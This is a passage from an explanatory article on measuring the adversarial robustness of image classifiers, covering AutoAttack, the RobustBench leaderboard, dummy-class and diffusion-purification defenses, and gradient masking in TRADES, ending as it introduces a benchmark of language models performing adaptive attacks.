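The guarantee applies only to the network and images used to build the ensemble. Liu and colleagues therefore built one ensemble for each norm and tested these ensembles on 45 other published defenses without adjusting them further. The new ensembles were at least as strong as AutoAttack and another automated method in all but one case, so AutoAttack's combination of attacks is good but not the best available.

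### Changes for randomized defenses

The same adversarial example may fool a randomized defense on one run and fail on the next, so Croce and Hein changed the attacks and the counting rule for such defenses.

Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each step, as in expectation over transformation, and runs once with each of the two untargeted losses. Cross-entropy is useful here because it keeps lowering the probability of the correct class even after the network has made an error. This makes the error more likely to recur when the random choices change. FAB is left out because it returns images very close to the decision boundary, where a slight change in the network can restore the correct answer.

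Square Attack keeps a change only if it improves the average score over 20 runs of the network. Croce and Hein reduced it to 1,000 iterations to limit the extra computation, but it still needs about 20,000 forward passes, four times as many as the standard version. To combine the attacks, they classified each adversarial example five times and kept the one that the network misclassified most often for each image. They reported the average accuracy on these examples.

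### What "parameter-free" means

Croce and Hein call the attacks parameter-free, meaning that the user doesn't have to choose the many constants they contain. Auto-PGD has a momentum of 0.75, an initial step of $2\epsilon$ and fixed checkpoints. FAB has a 10% pull back toward the original input, and Square Attack has a schedule for the size of its squares. Auto-PGD leaves only the number of iterations open, and AutoAttack fixes that too.

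AutoAttack's fixed values aren't the best for every network. Croce and Hein's original FAB experiments used a weaker pull toward the original image and a larger overshoot on the reduced ImageNet than on the smaller images. Andriushchenko and colleagues started with squares covering 5% of the image for l-infinity attacks on ImageNet and 80% for robust MNIST networks, whereas AutoAttack starts at 80% on every dataset. A specialist who tuned the attacks to a particular defense might therefore get a lower robust accuracy.

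Two research groups that use the standard version run the same test, so neither can make its defense look better by choosing a poor step size or too few iterations. They still have to choose the norm and the budget, and decide whether the network needs the randomized version. Deciding whether to run AutoAttack also requires judgment. In September 2021, its developers added automatic checks for cases where the standard version might be unsuitable or insufficient, according to the code's documentation, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*.

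## What large-scale measurement has found

Croce and Hein first used AutoAttack to re-evaluate other researchers' defenses. They collected 49 networks without random components, 43 trained to resist l-infinity perturbations and 6 to resist l2 perturbations. Most came from their developers, who had published them or sent them on request. Croce and Hein retrained the rest from released code. They tested each network with the norm and perturbation budget used in its paper.

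AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of the 49 networks. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8 of those. The median drop was about 4 points, and the largest was from 64.25% to 0%, on an MNIST network. Some papers had tested only a subset of the images, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

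In the one exception, AutoAttack left the defense with 52.84% accuracy, compared with the published 52.81%. The defense's developers had attacked it with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

The corrections also changed which defenses looked best. The first two rows below had the highest published figures on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Published robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
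| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Two methods were less robust than the PGD training they were supposed to improve, although their published figures suggested otherwise. Most of the networks that did best under AutoAttack used variations of PGD training, and the top two on CIFAR-10 were also trained on additional images.

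### What each attack contributed

The accuracies below, in percent, show how much the four attacks can differ on the same network. All rows except the last are for CIFAR-10.

| Network | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
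| Pang and colleagues' new loss | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Jacobian regularization | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| PGD training, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the ensemble succeeded on only 24 more of the 10,000 test images than its best member. Using diverse attacks helped little there because they mostly succeeded on the same images. On the network with bilateral adversarial training, the ensemble succeeded on 217 more images than FAB alone.

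Using several attacks also protects against the complete failure of one. An evaluation with APGD-CE alone would have put the robust accuracy of Pang and colleagues' network at 89.48%, but targeted APGD-DLR fooled it on every image. FAB failed on every image against k-Winners-Take-All, leaving the network at its clean accuracy of 79.28%, because the network's output jumps too abruptly for FAB's linear approximation. Square Attack reduced the accuracy to 20.44%, and a longer run with 10,000 queries and ten restarts reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so even the ensemble's 18.50% was a large overestimate.

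Targeted APGD-DLR was the most dependable of the four. By itself it gave a lower figure than the original paper for 45 of the 49 networks, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD-CE and 17 for Square Attack. Square Attack did this on all nine MNIST networks, however. Targeted APGD-DLR was also never more than 12 points worse than the best of the four attacks on any network. The largest shortfall was 59 points for FAB and 89 for APGD-CE. (Croce and Hein give 70 points for Square Attack, but their appendix includes a network on which it left 88.55% and targeted APGD-DLR left 0.01%.)

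### Randomized defenses

Croce and Hein also ran the randomized version of AutoAttack on defenses from three papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers reported in all nine comparisons, and by more than 10 points in seven of them.

The adversarially trained version of ME-Net had a published robust accuracy of 52.8%, which AutoAttack reduced to 26.3%. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced it to 32% with an attack designed for this defense. Croce and Hein tested the defense on only 1,000 images, which adds a sampling error of about 1.4 points, but the result suggests that a fixed set of attacks can sometimes match an expert's adaptive attack.

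Six of the nine comparisons involved JEM, a classifier that also works as a generative model. At a budget of 8/255, its three versions had published accuracies of about 20%, 42% and 48%, which Croce and Hein extrapolated from the JEM paper's tables. They attacked only the first version, JEM-0, without averaging over its random choices, then tested the other two on the same adversarial examples. Accuracy fell to 6.4%, 8.2% and 9.9%. Most of the apparent advantage of the second and third versions therefore came from the weakness of the JEM paper's attack.

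### RobustBench

A one-time audit goes out of date as new defenses appear. In 2020, Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test and comes with a library of downloadable networks. It admits a defense only if the network meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are not zero in general.
- It makes no random choices when it classifies an image.
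- It doesn't run an optimization loop for each input.

These rules exclude thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN, the kinds of defense that Athalye and colleagues had found to obstruct gradients. RobustBench excludes such defenses because, unless they come with a proof, they usually make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. The rules make the scores more trustworthy, but they would also exclude a good randomized defense.

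Each entry has two robust accuracies, one from AutoAttack and one called "best known", which may come from someone else's stronger attack. The website's maintainers invite such attacks, partly to discourage researchers from tailoring defenses to AutoAttack. Another column marks entries where AutoAttack's checks suggest that its result may be unreliable. That column reads "unknown" for 32 of the 99 entries in the main CIFAR-10 list, most of them older.

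In a copy of this list from April 2026, RobustBench gave a best known accuracy below the AutoAttack figure for 16 entries. For 11 of them, the developers had added MultiTargeted, a gradient attack that targets one wrong class after another. It lowered the accuracy by 0.13 points at most. The other five corrections were larger:

| Defense | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
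| MeanSparse, added to the 2024 leader | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, added to a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| Neural ODE block, added to a 2021 network | 71.28% | 64.20% | Examples transferred from the 2021 network |
| MixedNUTS, a mixture of two networks | 70.08% | 69.71% | An adaptive version of AutoAttack |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD-CE |

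The first three defenses each add a component to an adversarially trained network. MeanSparse, for example, suppresses small variations of a network's features around their average. The original networks had best known accuracies of 73.71%, 71.07% and 66.56%. Under AutoAttack alone, each addition seemed to raise robustness by 1 to 5 points. Under the stronger attacks, all three modified networks fell below the originals. The same happened on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the stronger attack, while the network without it scored 42.66%.

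AutoAttack's figures changed little for adversarially trained networks with ordinary architectures. For networks with unusual added components, the figures were too high by more than the components were supposed to add. The two columns agree for the remaining 83 entries, which could mean that a stronger attack failed or that nobody has tried one.

### The CIFAR-10 standings

The most closely watched list is for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. In April 2026, the leader was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., ICML 2024). It is a WideResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, trained adversarially on the dataset's own images and 300 million synthetic ones. Its clean accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy is at most 73.71%. An attacker can therefore fool it on at least 19.97% of the test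 images, all of which it classifies correctly when unmodified.

Several earlier entries show how the figure rose:

| Year | Additional training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | none | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | unlabeled images | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | extra images | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
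| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first number in a network's name is its number of layers, and the second is how many times wider than standard those layers are. The largest gain came in the first year, and later gains needed much bigger networks and far more images. The entries also differ in other training details, so the table can't separate the effect of the data from that of the network. Two entries from the 2024 paper allow a cleaner comparison because both used 300 million synthetic images. The smaller network, a WideResNet-82-8, reached 71.59%.

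In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues varied the training data for a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and learns how they relate to one another, while keeping its architecture fixed. Trained only on CIFAR-10 images, the model reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, clean accuracy rose to 94.40% and robust accuracy to 73.77%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, which they expect to be worse in transformers when data are scarce.

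Wu and colleagues trained their largest network for 10,000 epochs, and it reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. That would put it ahead of the 2024 leader, but it wasn't on the leaderboard in April 2026. They ran the attack themselves and compared their result only with the earlier record of 71.07%. Their baseline was a smaller transformer trained for 2,000 epochs. Using the larger network or training the smaller one for 6,000 epochs improved robustness over that baseline by about a point, and training the larger network for 10,000 epochs improved it by 3.7 points.

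Small differences on these lists may not reflect real differences in robustness. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 74%, the standard error is about 0.44 points. The gap between the vision transformer and the 2024 leader is 1.26 points, but the leaders from 2023 are only 0.38 points apart. The error in a comparison between two networks is often smaller because all the networks are tested on the same images. However, years of competition on one test set can favor methods that suit those images.

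### The cost in clean accuracy

The leader's clean accuracy of 93.68% is below that of ordinary networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from this list, none published after 2024, with networks that had no adversarial training. The best ordinary network reached 99.50%, which is 5.8 points above the leader and 12.0 points above the average robust network.

The best ordinary networks also have better architectures, which accounts for part of that gap. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap shrank to 7.6 points. For more than half of these comparisons, Bunzel had no accuracy figure for an ordinary network with the exact architecture and used a related one. Among exact matches alone, the average gap was 7.9 points, so the approximation made little difference.

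Mixing networks reduces the clean accuracy lost in making a classifier robust. One leaderboard entry combines a robust network with an ordinary one, learns how to weight their answers, and reaches 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 1.6 points higher than the 2024 leader's, but its robust accuracy is 5.7 points lower.

### Attacks compared with proofs

All of these robust accuracies are upper bounds. For one MNIST network, Croce and Hein could compare AutoAttack's result with a proven lower bound. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 93.96%, while a verifier had proved that at least 93.32% of the test images were robust. The true figure lies between the two, so at most 64 of the 10,000 images are undecided. Targeted APGD-DLR alone would have left a gap of 1.56 points. Square Attack, which left 93.97%, reduced the gap to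 0.65 points.

The simplest verifiers use interval arithmetic. They start with the range that each pixel value can take within the budget and compute, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output of every unit. Suppose an image has two values, both 0.5, and the budget is 0.1. A small network has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

1. Each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
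2. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does $h_1$.
3. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.2.
4. If the correct class leads by $h_1 - 3h_2$, its lead is at least $0.8 - 3 \times 0.2 = 0.2$. Since this is positive, no allowed perturbation can change the answer.

With a lead of $h_1 - 4.5h_2$, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.1, which doesn't prove robustness. The network is still robust at this image, because the smallest lead that any allowed image can produce is 0.1. The bound is lower because the calculation combines the lowest value of $h_1$, which requires both inputs to be 0.4, with the highest value of $h_2$, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.6, and no image satisfies both conditions.

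With more than two classes, the verifier repeats the calculation for each wrong class. Verified accuracy is the share of test images for which every lead stays positive. In a deep network with ordinary training, the ranges widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything. More precise verifiers track how the units depend on one another, which requires more computation. Researchers can also include the bounds in the training loss, so the network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow.

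The MNIST network was trained with a method designed for verification, and RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network from the same paper. At 8/255, that network's verified accuracy is 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 0.40 points higher, at 32.64%. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of the leading networks and the lowest in Bunzel's collection.

On networks like these, AutoAttack misses very few adversarial examples. The same can't be assumed for networks at the top of the leaderboard, because training a network for verification may also make it easier to attack with gradients. The verifiable network is the only one on the CIFAR-10 list with a proven figure. For the 2024 leader, the list gives an upper bound of 73.71% and no lower bound.

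### Measuring the attacks

Even without a proof, researchers can compare an attack with other attacks. AttackBench, a benchmark presented in 2025, compares attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes how AttackBench scores these attacks and extends the benchmark to ensembles.

A search for the smallest adversarial perturbation gives a distance for each image. An image counts as robust at every perturbation budget below its distance, so these distances can be used to plot robust accuracy against the budget. A stronger attack finds smaller perturbations, which leaves less area under the curve. AttackBench plots a frontier curve using the shortest distance that any attack in its collection found for each image, then scores each attack by how close its own curve comes to the frontier.

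Suppose that two attacks fool a network on four images at these distances:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Area up to a budget of 6 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.25 |

The frontier reaches zero robust accuracy at a budget of 6, so the areas stop there. An attack that found nothing would have an area of 6. The score, called the attack optimality index, is the share of the possible reduction that the attack achieves:

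$$\frac{6 - 4.5}{6 - 4.25} \approx 0.86 \text{ for A}, \qquad \frac{6 - 5}{6 - 4.25} \approx 0.57 \text{ for B}$$

Running both attacks and keeping the shorter distance for each image gives a score of 1. Attack B is useful, though weaker overall, because it finds shorter perturbations for images 2 and 4. Scionis and colleagues point out that AttackBench scores each attack separately, so its scores don't reflect this benefit. It also gives every attack the same number of queries (forward and backward passes through the network), even when an attack stops improving early.

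Scionis and colleagues built ensembles with a fixed total number of queries. They used a procedure similar to that of Liu and colleagues, but chose each addition by how much it improved the average score per extra query. They also adapted Auto-PGD to search for small perturbations, tightening the perturbation budget after each success and loosening it after each failure.

They chose the ensembles using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each. The average scores on the 13 new networks work out as follows, in percent:

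| Norm | AutoAttack | Ensemble with 4,000 queries | Ensemble with 12,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l1 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| l2 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| l-infinity | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

For the l-infinity norm, AutoAttack was close to the frontier, and on three of the 13 networks it beat even the largest ensemble. The ensembles improved on AutoAttack more for the l2 norm, where the smallest ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries per image at the usual l2 perturbation budget.

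The comparison somewhat favors the new ensembles. AutoAttack searches for any error within a fixed perturbation budget rather than for the smallest perturbation that causes one, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets and connect the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below a line, this overstates the area under it and lowers AutoAttack's score. The frontier and the ensembles also come from the same collection of attacks, which doesn't include AutoAttack.

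Other researchers have looked for ways to reduce the computation. Melis and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators can leave out AutoAttack's last two attacks for networks without obfuscated gradients. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) names another option, the Minimum-Margin Attack, which is meant to give reliable estimates with substantially less computation.

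Full curves also show whether a ranking depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved at least two places when the l-infinity budget changed. Some movement is unavoidable, because at a budget of zero the ranking depends only on clean accuracy. For the l-infinity norm, they found only one pair of networks that switched order above the usual budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet, so a network that narrowly leads another at that budget will probably still lead at a somewhat larger one.

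Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defenses by the area under the whole curve to avoid choosing a perturbation budget. But the area gives weight to large perturbations that a person would notice, and two networks can have the same area even if one is much more robust to small perturbations. When a threat model specifies a budget, accuracy at that budget is still the relevant number.

A score of 100% on the attack optimality index means only that no other attack in the collection found a shorter perturbation. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, so a defense that hides its gradients could weaken all of them at once, and the frontier would then also overestimate the defense's robustness.

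## Where the fixed ensemble overestimates robustness

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test. Its robustness estimates have proved reliable for networks with ordinary adversarial training, but they can be far too high when a defense changes what the network's outputs mean or when the evaluator can't compute correct gradients.

### Dummy classes

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) blamed this on forcing the network to put an image and its adversarial version in the same class. Their method, DUCAT, adds a "dummy" class for each real class, so a network for $K$ classes has $2K$ outputs. During training, an unmodified photograph of a cat gets a label that is 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat", and its adversarial version gets the label "dummy cat". At test time, a prediction of "dummy cat"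 counts as "cat".

Adding DUCAT to the PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 46.74% to 58.61%. That is a very large gain for a method that uses no extra images and little extra computation.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed that the gain in robustness was an illusion. An ordinary attack on an image of class $y$ tries to reach

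$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i < 0$$

The easiest way to do this is to raise $z_{y+K}$, the output for the correct class's own dummy, because training has taught the network to send adversarial examples there. The defense then maps the dummy back to the correct class. To cause a real error, the attacker has to beat both outputs:

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

Here is a made-up example with three classes, in which the image shows a cat:

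| | Original image | After an ordinary attack | After an attack on both outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Deer | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dummy cat | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Dummy deer | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dummy dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left side of the ordinary condition | 1 | −5 | −2 |
| Left side of the revised condition | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Final answer | cat | cat | deer |

The ordinary attack meets its own condition by a wide margin, but the classifier still answers "cat".

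DAWA maximizes a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the correct class and one for its dummy:

$$\alpha\, J(z, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J(z, y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

It first divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, which protects the gradient from rounding much as the DLR loss does. The weight $\alpha$ directs more of the attack against whichever of the two outputs is higher. With $c = 2$, close to the best value Yu and colleagues found for this defense, $\alpha$ is 0.88 for the original image in the example, so the attack works mostly against "cat". At the logits in the second column, $\alpha$ is about 0.00005, so the attack works almost entirely against "dummy cat".

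The next table gives robust accuracies, in percent, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MART and consistency training are also forms of adversarial training. The first two columns of figures come from Wang and colleagues, and the last comes from Yu and colleagues, who ran DAWA for 1,000 steps.

| Adversarial training | AutoAttack, no dummy classes | AutoAttack, with dummy classes | DAWA, with dummy classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
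| PGD | 46.74 | 58.61 | 29.52 |
| MART | 46.70 | 50.18 | 39.83 |
| Consistency | 47.72 | 57.18 | 31.32 |

All three defenses are less robust than the training method they were meant to improve. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where DUCAT with PGD training fell from 25.20% to 10.55%. PGD training alone reached 25.02% under AutoAttack.

For DUCAT with PGD training on CIFAR-10, the opening figure of the DAWA paper gives different accuracies from its table: 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under DAWA. The paper doesn't explain why the figure and table differ. The table's clean, PGD and AutoAttack accuracies match, to the second decimal, the averages over three training runs that Wang and colleagues had published. Yu and colleagues therefore probably copied those averages, and the figure may show a network that they attacked themselves. If so, the table's fall from 58.61% to 29.52% compares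 results for different sets of networks. The conclusion is the same either way, because the drop is about 29 points in the table and 30 in the figure.

### How AutoAttack met the mapping

Yu and colleagues blame the objective that AutoAttack's four attacks share. But the result depends on which outputs the attacks were given. AutoAttack compares the highest output with the correct label and stops attacking an image after the first success. If it runs on all $2K$ raw outputs, it counts "dummy cat" as an error and never tries its remaining attacks on that image. The evaluator then applies the mapping, which turns the supposed error back into a correct answer.

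Both papers suggest that this happened. Yu and colleagues describe how the mapping cancels a success that AutoAttack has already reported. Wang and colleagues' threat model gives the attacker the network's architecture, weights and gradients but not the mapping, because they don't consider it part of the network's computation.

An evaluator could avoid the problem by wrapping the network so that it has only $K$ outputs, $\max(z_k, z_{k+K})$ for each class $k$. The class with the highest output is then the defense's final answer, and the ordinary success condition applied to these outputs is the revised condition above. AutoAttack could run unchanged on the wrapped network. Yu and colleagues' comparison shows that 58.61% was the wrong number to report, but it doesn't show that the four attacks are too weak for the defense, because it doesn't include this test.

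The loss probably matters too. The Carlini-Wagner loss raises only the highest wrong output, which is usually the dummy, while cross-entropy raises all the other outputs to some extent. This would explain why 100 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss left 73.03% accuracy but 100 steps of PGD left only 62.71%.

Keeping the mapping secret wouldn't protect the defense for long. Wang and colleagues point out that the dummies can be in any order, but they concede that an attacker could work out the pairs from repeated queries. A few unmodified images of each class may even be enough. Training puts a quarter of each clean label on the matching dummy, so that dummy should often have the second-highest output on an unmodified image.

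### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. DiffPure, a well-known defense, adds noise to an incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove it over many steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and the denoising is meant to restore a natural image. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the original DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with estimated gradients.

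Exact gradients are hard to compute because back-propagation needs intermediate results from every denoising step, and these quickly fill memory. *ADBM* (2024) solves this with gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the results and recomputes the others when needed. The attack gets the full gradient but needs more computation.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) observes that most earlier papers on purification treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack, because it doesn't need the purifier's gradient. BPDA computes gradients as if the purifier returned the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this is nearly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but that diffusion purifiers substantially change even unmodified images. BPDA therefore gives the wrong gradient for diffusion purifiers.

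Computation is also a serious obstacle. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a weakened purifier with only nine diffusion steps, few enough to compute the gradient through all of them. After 100 iterations of PGD, the worst-case estimate of robust accuracy was 14.1%, or 9 of 64 images. The attack took two days on two A100 processors. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 images would take about ten months on the same hardware.

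Attacks on randomized purification defenses usually average the gradient over many random purifications, but the gradients may conflict. Suppose that one perturbation fools half of the possible purifications and the opposite perturbation fools the other half. The average gradient is then close to zero, although either perturbation would work half the time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that averaging weakens attacks in this way, and concentrates on the vulnerable purifications instead.

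The other problem is how to count successes. If an adversarial example fools the classifier 30% of the time, a single trial will usually record a failed attack. An attacker who can submit the same image ten times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%. *DiffHammer* therefore argues that a single trial understates the risk. That is right if the attacker can resubmit, but counting an attack as successful when any of the ten trials succeeds also penalizes randomness. If the defense misclassifies an unmodified image 5% of the time, it has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten trials. A fair comparison would apply the same number of trials to unmodified images.

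*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) challenges both the idea behind diffusion-based purification and the way it has been evaluated. It proves that a gradient attack on the whole system effectively targets the diffusion model rather than the classifier, so the purifier itself starts to produce adversarial images. It attributes the apparent robustness of these defenses to inaccurate gradients and to evaluations that test only one random purification. *DiffBreak* reports that the defense collapses when an evaluation accounts for randomness and resubmission.

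Other evidence also indicates that purifiers generally don't remove adversarial perturbations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested them in a deterministic white-box setting and concluded that they rely on randomness to evade the attack and cannot remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths or redirects it.

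Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which are hard for denoisers to remove. *TARO* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10, where it reduced accuracy to 0.0% for two diffusion purifiers. This result refutes the broad claim that the diffusion model turns any altered image back into a natural one. It doesn't refute a claim about l-infinity perturbations of 8/255, because the attack limits how different the image looks, not the norm of the perturbation. *TARO* reports that its own purifier is much more robust to the attack, but the purifier's developers ran that evaluation themselves.

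Part of the measured robustness may just reflect how difficult the attack is. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that a moderate amount of noise gives the highest robust accuracy. More noise lowers clean accuracy, while less noise makes the gradients easier for an attacker to compute. How easily an attacker can compute gradients is unrelated to how many adversarial examples exist.

### Gradient masking in TRADES

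A defense doesn't need an unusual component to mask its gradients. TRADES is one of the most widely used forms of adversarial training. It minimizes

$$J(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{KL}\big(p(x),\, p(x+\delta)\big)$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the class probabilities for the perturbed image differ from those for the original. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on robustness.

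Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. The accuracies of two of them, in percent, were:

| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.63 | 55.93 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41 | 28.72 |
| APGD-CE | 23.93 | 19.24 |
| APGD-DLR | 21.28 | 18.85 |
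| FAB | 21.67 | 19.20 |
| Square Attack | 24.26 | 12.15 |
| AutoAttack | 20.27 | 10.42 |

Under AutoAttack, the unstable network is only about half as robust as the regular one, yet anyone choosing between them by clean accuracy and PGD would pick the unstable one. Square Attack was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks on the regular network and by far the strongest on the unstable one, which is a clear sign of masked gradients.

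This case is mostly a success for AutoAttack, because the overestimate comes from PGD. The 10.42% figure may still be too high, though. It depends heavily on Square Attack, which might find more adversarial examples in a longer run, as it did against k-Winners-Take-All.

Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of settings. They classed a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. At a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

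| | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\beta = 1$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $\beta = 3$ | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| $\beta = 6$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 also prevented the problem at $\beta = 3$ with batches of 128, but not at $\beta = 1$.

To see when the masking began, Li and colleagues used the gradient at the point where PGD stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the box. This estimate is near zero if PGD has converged. In an unstable run it rose sharply within a single epoch, while accuracy under PGD barely changed. In some epochs the network even classified the perturbed training images better than the originals, as happens with label leaking. Label leaking does not explain this result, however, because the attack used in TRADES does not use the correct label. Li and colleagues think that the network instead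 learns to make its gradients useless, since that also keeps its output probabilities for the original and perturbed images close together. Some runs later recovered without intervention, which inspired a remedy that adds random noise to the images when the estimate gets too high.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

The best argument for a fixed test is that nobody would design a special attack for each of these TRADES networks, since nothing about them looks suspicious. A fixed test requires no insight into the defense, and its results can be compared across ordinary networks. An adaptive attack can be tailored to a new defense, but the result depends on who designs it. High accuracy under such an attack may mean that the defense is good or that the attacker missed a stronger attack.

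The evaluation of DUCAT illustrates the second problem. Wang and colleagues considered an attacker who tries to avoid the dummy of the correct class. They ran 10 steps of PGD toward a randomly chosen target and found that DUCAT with PGD training kept 70.23% accuracy, compared with 65.10% under the untargeted attack. They concluded that targeted attacks were no more dangerous than untargeted ones. But PGD training without dummy classes kept 73.02% under the same targeted attack. DUCAT therefore trailed by almost 3 points, after leading by 13 under the untargeted attack, which should have been a warning. They also tried only one random target per image, although an attacker can try every wrong class in turn.

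Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed test reflects the defenses its designers knew about, so new defenses will get around it, and that adaptive attacks take too much manual work for each defense. They want a general method that can evaluate new defenses automatically. DAWA is a good adaptive attack on one family of defenses, but it isn't a general method, because someone has to specify which output is the dummy for each class.

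A low robust accuracy under AutoAttack is conclusive, so the disagreement about fixed tests matters only for high figures. The record of the RobustBench leaderboard gives good reason to accept a high figure for another variant of adversarial training with an ordinary architecture. If a defense adds outputs, purifies its input or makes random choices, a high figure should be only the start of the evaluation. An adaptive attack is then worth the work, and someone who would be pleased to see the defense fail should design it.

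### Asking language models to break defenses

If skilled attackers are scarce, a program might do their work. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but they were thinking of fixed procedures. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can carry out these attacks when given the ability to read files and run code.

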